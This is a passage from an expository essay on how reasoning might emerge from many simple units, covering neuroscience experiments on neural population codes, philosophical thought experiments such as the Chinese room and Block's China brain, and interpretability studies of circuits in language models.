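
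| Point on the curve | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the full rise | about 14 |
| Half | about 22 |
| Nine tenths | about 37 |

Mice therefore begin to notice stimulation at 14 neurons but need more to detect it reliably. This makes the finding easier to reconcile with the rat results, since the rats also missed the stimulation of one cell most of the time. Dalgleish and colleagues suggest that the choice of cells may also help explain the difference. They activated excitatory cells near the surface of the cortex, whereas most of the single-cell experiments used deeper cells that send signals out of it.

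Thirty-seven cells is a tiny part of a mouse's brain, which has about 70 million, but other cells had to turn their activity into a lick. The mice had spent days learning that activity in this region meant sugar water. With practice, they got better at detecting activity in small groups of cells, whether the researchers activated the same cells each day or different ones. This suggests that much of the learning took place in the parts of the brain that received the cells' signals.

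### How a population code is read

A group of cells can carry information that none of them carries alone. For example, four cells might each fire fastest for motion in a different direction (right, up, left or down). Each fires 10 pulses a second when nothing moves, and faster or slower depending on how closely the motion matches the cell's own direction.

| Cell | Strong motion, up and to the right | Strong motion, up and to the left | Weak motion, up and to the right |
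|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 18 | 2 | 14 |
| Up | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| Left | 2 | 18 | 6 |
| Down | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Right minus Left | 16 | −16 | 8 |
| Up minus Down | 12 | 12 | 6 |

The Up cell fires 16 pulses for both kinds of strong motion, so its rate does not distinguish them, but the two differences do. In the first column, the differences are 12 up and 16 to the right, which gives an angle of about 37 degrees above the horizontal. The weak motion gives 6 and 8, the same angle at half the strength. A later neuron could read part of this code by adding its inputs. With a weight of 1 from Right and −1 from Left, it would fire only for rightward motion.

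Groups also help with noise, because random errors in different cells partly cancel. If one MT cell does about as well as a monkey on the dot task, a monkey with thousands of them should do much better. In a 1992 simulation by Britten and colleagues, 16 independent cells together had a threshold only a quarter of the monkeys'. But neighbouring cells tend to make the same errors at the same time, and shared errors do not cancel. With a moderate correlation of 0.25 between cells, no group, however large, got below 36% of the monkeys' threshold. The monkeys may also have used cells poorly suited to the task, or compared the cells' activity imprecisely.

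The monkeys' mistakes helped to show whether they relied on few cells or many. In *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, Britten, Newsome and colleagues compared trials on which the motion was the same but the monkey's choices differed. Someone guessing at random which of two such trials led to which choice would be right half the time. Knowing how fast one cell fired on each trial raised this to about 55%, across 299 cells in four monkeys. If each choice had followed one cell's activity exactly, the figure for that cell would have been 100%. Because the link was weak but appeared in cells across the whole sample, the researchers concluded that monkeys combine signals from many neurons.

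### Cells that mix several things

Many real cells, especially in the prefrontal cortex, don't have an obvious job like each cell in the four-cell example. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings from 237 prefrontal cells in monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. Many cells responded to combinations, such as a particular picture in one position during one kind of test. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, report similar findings in several other regions. They see the Jennifer Aniston cell as a rare extreme on a continuous range.

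The seaside baker, who is shut on winter Sundays and summer weekdays, shows why such mixing is useful. A threshold unit cannot compute the closing rule from one cell for "Sunday" and another for "summer", but it can if a third cell fires only for summer Sundays. With weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5, the unit gets all four cases right, since the sum is 1 when the shop is shut and 0 when it is open. With these three cells, it could learn any rule that sorts the four cases into "open" and "shut".

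Rigotti and colleagues measured this flexibility as the number of independent dimensions in the cells' activity. The monkeys' task had 24 conditions, and on correct trials the activity was varied enough for a simple unit to sort the conditions in a very large number of ways. When the monkeys made errors, the activity had fewer dimensions, although the pictures could still be identified from it. The monkeys' success was therefore correlated with a property of the group that no single cell has, but a loss of attention might explain both the errors and the drop in dimensions.

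### Patterns that appear with an inference

Few experiments have recorded neurons during something as close to reasoning as the woman's conclusion about the baker. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in neurosurgical patients who learned which of two buttons to press for each of four pictures. Occasionally, without warning, all the correct answers reversed. A patient who got one picture wrong could infer that the other three answers had changed too. Some patients made this inference from the start, some only after an explanation, and some not at all.

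In the sessions where patients made the inference, a new pattern appeared across the cells of the hippocampus. The researchers trained a program to tell from the cells' activity which set of answers was in force, using only some of the pictures, and then tested it on the others. The program could succeed on those only if the cells represented the set of answers in the same way whatever the picture, which the researchers call an abstract representation. They found one in the hippocampus but not in the amygdala, medial frontal cortex or ventral temporal cortex, and it appeared whether patients had learned by trial and error or from instructions.

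*Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice* describes a related experiment in which people and mice had to join two facts they had learned separately. They first learned that certain sounds went with certain sights, and later that some of the sights led to a reward. Then they heard only the sounds. Hippocampal activity during a sound was greater when the person or mouse went on to infer the outcome correctly, and its pattern resembled the pattern for the sight that linked the sound to the reward. This is quite like thinking "it is Sunday", recalling "the baker closes on Sundays" and concluding "the shop is shut".

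Neither result shows that the hippocampus does the reasoning. In 1953, surgeons removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides. Afterwards he could hardly form new memories but still scored above average on intelligence tests. The hippocampus may supply the remembered premises while other regions use them. For example, Courellis (2025) reports that the activity of context-representing cells in the medial frontal cortex just after the instructions predicts how much people slow down when they switch tasks.

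### From many cells to a few

A group code and a single-cell code can occur in the same decision at different times. Daniels, Flack and Krakauer (2017), in *Dual Coding Theory Explains Biphasic Collective Computation in Neural Decision-Making*, analysed recordings from 169 channels in the prefrontal cortex of one monkey doing the dot task. The monkey saw the dots, waited for a signal, and then moved its eyes.

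Just before the signal, no single channel carried more than a tenth of a bit of information about the choice, where one bit would settle it. All the channels together predicted more than 80% of choices, and about 20 of them could do nearly as well. By the time the eyes moved, the prediction was almost perfect, and one or two channels were enough.

To explain the change, Daniels and colleagues used a model in which each cell excites all the others. If xᵢ is the state of cell i, then

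τ × (rate of change of xᵢ) = s − xᵢ + noise + c × (sum of the other cells' firing rates)

Here s is the evidence from the dots, τ is 10 milliseconds, and c is the strength of the connections. Each cell's firing rate is tanh(xᵢ), which levels off as xᵢ grows. C is c multiplied by the number of other cells. Without noise, when C is below 1, the activity fades once the evidence stops. When C is above 1, the group settles into one of two stable states, one for each direction, and the choice develops over roughly τ/(C − 1). With C at 1.05, that is 200 milliseconds, long enough to collect evidence from cells whose own activity would each fade within about 10 milliseconds. With C at 2, it is 10 milliseconds, and every cell quickly takes on the group's choice.

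On this account, a single cell predicts the choice perfectly because the group's result has already reached it. The evidence comes from one region of one monkey's brain, and a recording channel may pick up more than one cell. But it shows how two seemingly opposed findings, weak signals spread over many cells and strong signals in a few, could both be right.

The model can also be described in both of the ways that David Barack and John Krakauer distinguish in *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021). The view they name after the physiologist Charles Sherrington explains cognition by particular cells and the connections between them. The view they name after John Hopfield explains it by the states of a whole population and how they change, and it matters much less which cell does what. A Sherringtonian account of the model would describe its connections, while a Hopfieldian one would say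 that the population moves towards one of two stable states. Barack and Krakauer think Hopfieldian explanations are more promising for cognition, but both kinds rely on many cells working together.

### Signalling a decision and making it

When a monkey answers by moving its eyes, the firing of the motor neurons that turn them perfectly predicts the answer and causes it, but the monkey has decided before they fire. A cell can therefore signal a decision and help carry it out without making it.

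The same may be true of cells that become active earlier. In the lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, cells fire faster and faster as evidence from the dots builds up, which made the area a leading candidate for the place where the monkey decides. Daniels and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which silencing large parts of LIP had little effect on monkeys' choices, while silencing MT impaired them badly. LIP may normally contribute, with other areas taking over when it is silenced, but the result shows that monkeys can decide without the cells whose activity looked most like deciding.

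MT activity also does not determine everything a monkey or a person sees. Hedges, Gartshteyn and colleagues (2011), in *Dissociation of Neuronal and Psychophysical Responses to Local and Global Motion*, used displays in which small elements moved one way while the overall pattern moved another. MT cells responded to the motion of the small elements, while human observers mainly saw the overall motion.

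Recordings from the whole brain make it even harder to pick out a deciding cell. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), by the International Brain Laboratory, combined recordings of 621,733 neurons from 139 mice that turned a wheel to move a striped pattern to the centre of a screen. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain, so finding it in a cell does not show that the cell decides which way to turn the wheel.

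The best candidate for a single cell that decides is probably the Mauthner cell, which most fish have on each side of the hindbrain. It combines signals from the ears, eyes and skin, and a single pulse from it can make the whole fish turn quickly away from danger. Fish that have lost their Mauthner cells can still escape because neighbouring cells start similar turns, though they often escape more slowly. Deciding in this sense is much less than reasoning. The cell has one response to one kind of problem, and nothing suggests that it could use "danger on the left" as a premise for anything except turning right.

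### Size and organisation

The human brain shows that a larger group of neurons does not always reason better than a smaller one. About 69 billion of its 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and only about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. Yet a few people are born without a cerebellum, including a 24-year-old woman whom doctors in China described in 2014. She had not walked until she was seven, and she still walked unsteadily and slurred her speech, but she understood what people said to her and was married with a daughter. Much smaller injuries to the cortex can take away a person's ability to understand speech or make plans.

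The cerebellum plays some part in thought. In 1998 Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman described 20 patients with damage to it, many of whom had trouble with planning and abstract reasoning. But a person can lose the cerebellum, and with it four fifths of her neurons, and keep much more than a fifth of her ability to reason. Where each neuron goes therefore matters a great deal in the argument that adds neurons one at a time.

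A likely reason is that the cerebellum and cortex are wired differently. Most cells in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells, which typically have only about four main inputs each and do not excite one another. Cells in the cortex do excite one another, so a group of them can keep a signal going and build on it, as in the model of the monkey's decision. Elephants fit the same pattern. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly 98% of them are in its cerebellum.

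Evidence also comes from paper wasps, whose very small brains have roughly a million neurons. In *Transitive inference in Polistes paper wasps*, Elizabeth Tibbetts and colleagues (2019) trained wasps on neighbouring pairs from a series of five colours, A to E. In each pair, the later colour brought a mild electric shock and the earlier one was safe. They then offered B and D, which the wasps had never seen together. Each had been safe in one pair and dangerous in another, so memory of the shocks alone would not favour either. The wasps chose B more often, as they would if they had put the colours in order.

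A single threshold unit can pass the same test, although choosing B over D looks like reasoning from "B is safer than C" and "C is safer than D" to "B is safer than D". The unit has one input for each colour on the left, with weights of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 for A to E, and one for each colour on the right, with the signs reversed. It fires, meaning "go left", when the sum exceeds 0. With B on the left and D on the right, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so it correctly chooses B. An ordinary learning rule that starts with every weight at 0 and corrects errors on the four neighbouring pairs arrives at these weights, and the unit then gets all ten pairs right.

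So the wasps' success does not show that they think through the intermediate step, and cannot show how many neurons reasoning needs. On the modest reading, both the wasps and the unit do a little of what reasoning requires, because they apply what they learned to new cases. The unit depends on other cells to recognise the colours, while a wasp recognises them itself. Honeybees failed a similar test in 2004, but they have about as many neurons as paper wasps, so the number of neurons does not explain the difference in results. The experimenters trained the bees with sugar instead of shocks, which may explain some of it.

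## Thought experiments about minds made of mindless parts

A threshold unit can choose the safer of two colours without knowing what a colour is. On the emergence view, such units could, if suitably connected, form a system that does know what a colour is. Many people find that hard to believe, and recordings from monkeys or wasps won't persuade them, because recordings show what cells do but can't show whether that activity amounts to understanding. Philosophers have therefore imagined thinking systems whose workings are completely visible and asked whether anything in them understands or feels.

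### Leibniz's mill

In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive. If it were enlarged to the size of a mill, with its parts in proportion, a visitor could walk inside. The visitor would find parts pushing one another, but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine.

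Duncan points out in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* that it is not clear how the argument works. If Leibniz meant only that the machine doesn't perceive because none of its parts do, he committed the fallacy of composition. A visitor to a giant version of the device that adds two-digit numbers would see ten units switching on and off, but no addition in any of them. To see that the device adds, he would have to trace the connections and learn which numbers the input lines stand for.

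Duncan mentions two better interpretations. On one of them, perception can't be explained in mechanical terms, so even a visitor who understood every connection could not explain it. This argument needs the further premise that shapes and motions never explain perception. The premise is tempting if perception includes felt experience, for the same reasons that lead Chalmers to think consciousness is strongly emergent. It is much less tempting for reasoning, because a visitor who has traced the adding device's connections can explain why it gets its sums right.

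The other interpretation is based on the unity of the perceiver. A perception brings many things together in one perceiver, while a machine is just many things. James's twelve men raise the same difficulty. A further premise in this interpretation is that only something without parts can be a single perceiver. As James recognised, neither a brain nor a single cell could then be a perceiver.

### The Chinese room

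Searle's best-known argument is about understanding. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In a story of this kind, a man's hamburger arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear this infer, without being told, that he didn't eat the hamburger. Schank's programs could give similar answers, and some researchers held that such programs literally understood the stories.

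In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined that he, knowing no Chinese, was locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to which others, and he recognises the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the characters coming in are stories and questions, and the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program would not understand the stories either, because it would have nothing that he lacks.

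According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stock of characters, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. He would be like a neuron, which contributes to a brain's understanding without understanding anything itself. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

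Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, argues that neither version of Searle's argument works. In the original version, Searle infers that the system doesn't understand because the man doesn't. This is like inferring that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because Bill, its cleaner, hasn't. Copeland does not claim that the system understands, only that Searle has not shown that it doesn't. Supporters of the systems reply do claim that it understands, and Searle had reason to complain that they simply assume this.

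The version with the memorised rules is valid only with the extra premise that if a person can't do something, no part of him can. Copeland offers a counterexample in which part of a man can prove theorems that the man himself can't. Researchers kidnap him and install a program on a spare patch of his cortex, where it proves theorems in a branch of logic he has never studied. He watches the results on a screen but doesn't understand them.

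Searle could reply that the patch only produces strings of symbols and does not prove anything in the sense that requires understanding. But he would then be relying on a general claim about symbols, so whether the man had memorised the rules would make no difference.

### Whether symbols can amount to meaning

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, made that general claim explicit:

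1. Computer programs are purely formal. Their rules deal with symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols by formal rules ("syntax") is not enough for meaning ("semantics").
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

This argument does not reason from parts to wholes, so it does not commit the fallacy of composition. It depends almost entirely on its third step. Searle supports that step by noting that the man in the room could get bored and decide that the symbols stand for chess moves, while somebody looking through the window might read them as stock-market predictions, even though the rules would be the same in each case.

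However, what the symbols are about may depend on where the inputs come from, as with the threshold unit. Some of Searle's critics therefore proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle answered that he could sit inside the robot and follow the rules without knowing that some symbols came from a camera and others moved an arm, so he would understand no more than before. But this again draws a conclusion about the whole robot from what the man inside it understands. Searle also pointed out that his critics were conceding that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. An emergentist can accept this, because a brain is connected to eyes and hands too.

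Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but denied that he was entitled to the third step. They invented a parallel argument about light:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are not enough for luminance.
4. So electricity and magnetism are not enough for light.

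In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. An opponent could have argued that electromagnetic forces are not enough to produce light by asking a man to wave a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark. The opponent would still have been wrong, because the man waves the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible light. At one wave per second, each wave would be 300,000 kilometres long, and the human eye responds only to waves shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre. The Churchlands conclude that a room in which nobody can detect any understanding likewise does not show what symbols could or could not do in a very different arrangement.

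Searle replied that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, while symbols, considered just as symbols, can only cause the next step of a program. A real computer has other effects, such as giving off heat, but anyone who appeals to those has abandoned the claim that the right program would produce a mind in any material.

Searle is right that the two cases differ, because physicists could explain how faster waves would affect the eye, and nobody had a comparable explanation of how symbols would acquire meaning. But he overlooks the possibility that understanding depends on how a system's physical states cause one another. Cells and transistors could share the same causal pattern, as in the adding device. Searle thought it obvious that no such pattern was enough for understanding, since a man could reproduce the pattern of a Chinese speaker's synapses with water pipes and valves. His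 critics don't find this obvious, and the pipe example gives them no new reason to agree.

Even if Searle is right that the room does not understand the stories, it may still reason. It gets from "the hamburger was burnt and he left without paying" to "he did not eat it", and it handles many other stories equally well. On the modest reading, that looks like reasoning. Searle could object that the room has no premises, because a premise has to mean something and the symbols mean nothing to the room. On the demanding reading, something in the room must also take the premises to support the conclusion, but the man only takes the rules to require a certain symbol.

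### A hall full of people

The original room works more like an ordinary computer following a list of instructions than like a network. So in 1990 Searle imagined a hall full of people who speak only English and who do the work of the units and connections in an artificial neural network. In Copeland's more detailed description, the people could pass one another green tokens for excitation and red ones for inhibition, with the number of tokens representing the weight of the connection. Each person would have a list of whom to give tokens to, and a trainer would shout corrections to the lists until the hall answered Chinese questions correctly. None of the people would understand Chinese, and Searle thought the hall as a whole could not learn what any Chinese word meant.

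If his reason is that none of the people understands, this is the fallacy of composition again. Churchland and Churchland answer that no neuron in their brains understands English either, although their whole brains do. They also think the hall is misleadingly small. With one person for each neuron and a child to run along each connection, a simulation of a human brain would take at least 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. Churchland and Churchland would expect such a system to think, though they grant that it might not.

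Copeland's second objection is that the network might understand Chinese even if the hall imitating it didn't. Searle himself insists that a simulation can lack the powers of the original, since nobody can digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion. So a simulation's failure to understand doesn't show that the original would fail too. The inference would be sound if the people in the hall reproduced every relevant feature of the network exactly, but Copeland doubts that they could do this with tokens for a network large enough to handle Chinese.

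Searle has a better argument than the example of the hall. He accepts that a large enough crowd might acquire mental features that its members lack, but he denies that it would do so by computing. A single person, working through the steps one at a time, could carry out any computation that the crowd could. If that person doesn't come to understand Chinese by computing, Searle argues, neither does the crowd. This argument also draws a conclusion about a whole system from a fact about a person within it, so it relies on the claim that symbols never amount to meaning.

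Searle accepts that thought is emergent, and compares it to the liquidity of water. He thinks neurons that individually understand nothing produce understanding together, through causal powers that other materials might or might not have. But he denies that the neurons' organisation, described as a computation, is enough to produce it.

### Block's nation

Ned Block's example targets consciousness and, in particular, the functionalist definition of mental states by their causes and effects. One version of functionalism describes a mind by a "machine table", which lists what the system does for every combination of its present state and its input. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, first published in 1978, Block gives the table for a machine that sells Coke for ten cents:

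| Present state | A nickel (5 cents) comes in | A dime (10 cents) comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release nothing and go to state 2 | Release a Coke and stay in state 1 |
| 2 | Release a Coke and go to state 1 | Release a Coke and a nickel and go to state 1 |

Four people could run this machine if each handled one of the four combinations and a card on the wall showed the current state. They would charge the right price and give the right change, although none of them would need to know what a Coke cost.

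Block imagines a far larger table that describes a human mind. Each of the billion people then living in China gets a two-way radio and is responsible for one combination of state and input. Satellites display the present state, and the radios connect the people to an artificial body. For an hour, this system responds to everything as a particular person would. Block doubts that the system has any experiences. If it has none, then functionalism is false for experiences, because the system has all the causes and effects that functionalism requires.

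Block relies on an intuition about the whole system, so he doesn't commit the fallacy of composition. He doesn't infer that the nation lacks experiences from a lack in its citizens, who all have experiences of their own. He admits that a lump of grey matter seems just as unlikely to have experiences, but people know that brains have them because they have brains and experiences themselves. He adds that the nation winces because its designers wanted it to imitate a person, so its wincing is no evidence of pain. This removes one reason to attribute feelings to the nation, but gives no reason to deny that it has them.

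The Churchlands objected that the intuition concerns far too small a system. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports their estimate that the job would take at least 10^30,000,000 people. The number is so large because Block assigns people to combinations of states and inputs, not to neurons. A hundred million input lines, each on or off, already allow about that many different inputs. If each person replaced one neuron, 86 billion people could stand in for the cells, so the objection is much weaker against a nation organised like a brain.

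Block has much less doubt that the nation could have beliefs. If the people carried out the same steps that psychologists find in human thinking, he writes, there would be good reason to think the system had beliefs and memories. Pautz and Stoljar, in *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, confirm that he regards the nation as intelligent and denies only that it has experience. If the nation imitated the woman on her way to the baker's, the artificial body would turn back, and on Block's view the system could believe that the shop was shut, though none of the billion citizens had ever heard of the shop. An emergentist about reasoning can therefore use the nation as an example, even if it counts against functionalism about feeling.

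### Which organisation is enough

None of these cases refutes the emergence argument, but they show that "suitably connected" needs explaining and that some obvious explanations, such as correct behaviour, fail. Another of Block's imaginary machines, which Pautz and Stoljar describe, stores every sensible conversation. Whatever anyone types, the machine looks up a conversation that begins that way and gives the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block credits it with the intelligence of a toaster. The programmers did any reasoning when they wrote the list of conversations.

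Processing information, loosely defined, is not enough for understanding either. Searle points out that a stomach has inputs and outputs that someone could describe as information, so a supporter of the systems reply has to explain why stomachs don't understand anything.

Hilary Putnam wanted to avoid saying that a swarm of bees feels pain, so he ruled that nothing capable of pain consists of parts that are themselves organised in the way that pain requires. Block answers with a story about people smaller than electrons, who fly tiny spaceships in formations that imitate atoms. A traveller eats food made of these imitation atoms until most of her body consists of them. Her synapses work just as before, so Block thinks she would still think and feel. If he is right, whether a thing has a mind depends on how its parts contribute to the whole, not on whether the parts have minds.

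The remaining proposals disagree about how much of the brain a thinking system must copy. Block holds that intelligence requires the right computation. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), he has recently defended the possibility that consciousness requires biological processes below the level of computation. Mary's Room's *China brain* explains that the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini ties mental states to specific kinds of mechanism, which a nation with radios need not contain. Searle holds that a thinking system needs causal powers equal to the brain's, but he does not identify them.

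An emergentist can be much more specific about addition, because they can trace the connections in the ten-unit device and work out which sums would go wrong if a particular connection were removed. Nobody can yet give an equally complete account of the connections that let a person understand why the man in the restaurant left without paying.

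## Which parts of an artificial network carry its reasoning

To understand what the machine in Leibniz's mill was doing, a visitor would have to trace its connections. Researchers can do this much more thoroughly in an artificial network than in a brain. The computer that runs a language model stores every weight and calculates the activity of every unit, so researchers can read or change any of these numbers and run the same question again.

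A network's reasoning is hard to trace mainly because the network has so many parts. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between the words of a text, and a set of units, which process the information at each word. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has more than 450,000 units, with about 14,000 in each of its 32 layers. Researchers therefore look for a circuit, a small set of units and connections that accounts for one piece of the model's behaviour.

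### Finding the units that matter

Changing units one at a time and rerunning the model would be slow, so researchers first estimate each unit's influence, a procedure called attribution. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with two unfinished sentences, "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". The first needs "are" and the second needs "is". For each unit,

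attribution = (activity on the first sentence − activity on the second) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for "are" over "is" would rise if the unit's activity rose slightly. If a unit's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.5, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A unit whose activity differs between the nouns but has no effect on the verb scores 0. So does a unit that is equally active for both sentences, even if the model can't produce any verb without it.

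Attribution assumes that a unit's effect is proportional to the change in its activity, which is only roughly true. Researchers check the result by ablation, setting a unit's activity to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on the other sentence. They can also multiply the activity by a number, which they call steering.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used ablation to test whole circuits for choosing the right verb. Suppose the model's preference for the right verb is 5 normally and 1 when every unit has its average activity. If the preference is 4.6 when only the circuit works normally, the circuit's faithfulness is

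(4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9

If the preference is 1.4 when everything except the circuit works normally, the same calculation gives 0.1. A perfect circuit would score 1 on the first test and 0 on the second. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of about 200 units came close to both scores. The attention parts kept working throughout, so these results depended on much more than the 200 units.

### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

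A unit that matters for one task often responds to something different elsewhere. Arora and colleagues found a unit that contributes to the answer almost only when a sum ends in 1. A language model that was given examples of the unit's activity described it as responding to the word "and" before a list. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more things than it has units. Each thing it represents, such as Texas or music, is a feature. Three features can share two units:

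| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 1 | 0 |
| Texas | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Music | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When several features are present, their numbers add. A later unit can detect Texas by giving Unit 1 a weight of −0.5 and Unit 2 a weight of 0.87. Its sum is about 1 for Texas alone, 0.5 for Texas with one other feature, and never above 0 without Texas. With a threshold of 0.25, it makes a mistake only when all three features are present, because their numbers then cancel. Two units can therefore represent three features with few errors if most features are absent most of the time. But Unit 2 alone doesn't track a single feature, since it rises for Texas and falls for music. In this example, Texas corresponds to a direction, (−0.5, 0.87), in a space with one axis for each unit.

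*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that polysemantic units form in small networks built to study this effect. It also suggests that units in the first layers of language models are very mixed because each feature there is probably rare. The idea that a concept can be spread over many units is older. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. It resembles the population codes in brains.

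By 2024 many researchers had concluded that single units were the wrong things to study. They trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders and transcoders, to represent a layer's activity or its calculations using a much larger set of elements. Only a few elements are active at a time, and ideally each stands for one feature.

Two studies from 2026 partly restored the case for treating single units as meaningful parts of a network's reasoning. One, by Arora and colleagues, found that circuits made of ordinary units could be as small and as faithful as circuits made of learned features. Earlier comparisons used a layer's output, where the contributions of different units are already mixed. Using the units' own activity made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and a better attribution method closed the remaining gap with feature circuits.

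Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are close copies of single units. In the later layers of the models they examined, these copies account for roughly half or more of all feature activity. When they trained a transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times were copies of units.

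They also found that a unit's strongest responses usually have one clear meaning, while its weaker responses are more mixed. Some meanings seem to require several units. When Google's Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic units become active in one layer, none of them dedicated to red. Transcoder features that combine two to four units pick out the colour cleanly. Researchers therefore have to check in each case whether a single unit carries the meaning.

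### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model might reach the correct answer, Austin, in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers used attribution to pick out 257 units, after excluding 12 that were active on every question and therefore seemed to carry no information about this one. From the 257, they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital" (six units), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three).

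The units match their group names only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" units responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" units responds to words that end in "un".

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activity of each by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's preferred answer for every group except "state", and the changes matched the groups' names. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. The lack of an effect for "state" doesn't prove that the group does nothing, since other units may provide the same information.

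The researchers then tested the most influential unit in the "say a capital" group on 50 questions about different cities, varying its activity from zero to twice its normal level. In most of the questions, changing this one unit could switch the model's first choice from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

This is a large effect for one unit out of more than 450,000. But when the model answers "Texas", it has still correctly identified the state Dallas is in, so changing the unit leaves the first step intact. The unit doesn't seem to contain the second step either, because it has the same effect in questions about many different states, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it stores which capital belongs to which state. It seems to help determine what kind of answer the model gives, while other units supply the particular city.

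### The same question in another model

The experiment follows an earlier one at the AI company Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They used a transcoder with 30 million features and also grouped features by hand. The groups in Llama match theirs, even though the two studies used different models and divided up the activity differently. This match is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Arora and colleagues knew the earlier groups when they chose 23 units out of 257. The steering results are better evidence, since the choice of names could not have produced them.

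Lindsey and colleagues also tested how the groups of features affect one another. Suppressing the "Dallas" features reduced the activity of the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features. Suppressing the "capital" features reduced the activity of the "say a capital" features but left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. The network therefore processes the state and the request for a capital separately before combining them.

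In their most convincing test, they replaced the intermediate step by suppressing the "Texas" features and activating the "California" features they had found with a question about Oakland. The sentence still mentioned Dallas, but the model completed it with "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have produced California's capital.

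Lindsey and colleagues found direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin", in addition to the route through Texas. They report that the model typically uses parallel routes, and that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the sentences they tried. A diagram with six groups leaves out much of what the model does, even for a question this simple.

### Twenty-eight units that add

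In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a small group of units in Llama 3.1 8B that seems to carry out a whole step. When asked questions such as "what month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, and later converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle and might have found the answer by moving six places around it.

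Much of the adding takes place in 28 units in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer. The model uses the same units for ordinary sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. The units form clusters, each of which works like a dial that returns to its starting position after a fixed number of steps, and the dials' combined positions specify the sum. A dial with a period of 2 distinguishes odd numbers from even ones. A dial with a period of 10 has the same position for 4, 14 and 24, but dials with periods of 20 and 50 together distinguish them.

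Feucht and colleagues took the part of the model's activity that carries the sum in "6 + 8 =" (14) and inserted it into questions about months. The model then answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. They also took this activity from month questions the model got wrong, such as "what is twenty months after October?", and inserted it into addition problems. In 63% of these tests, the model then gave the correct sum (30 in this example), so it had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

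Shabalin and Piotrowski tested the importance of these units indirectly, by removing the contributions of the matching transcoder features. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. As in the ten-unit adding device, the whole group represents the sum. A cluster that tracks only whether a number is odd or even would respond the same way to 14 and 16.

### Separate units for separate kinds of reasoning

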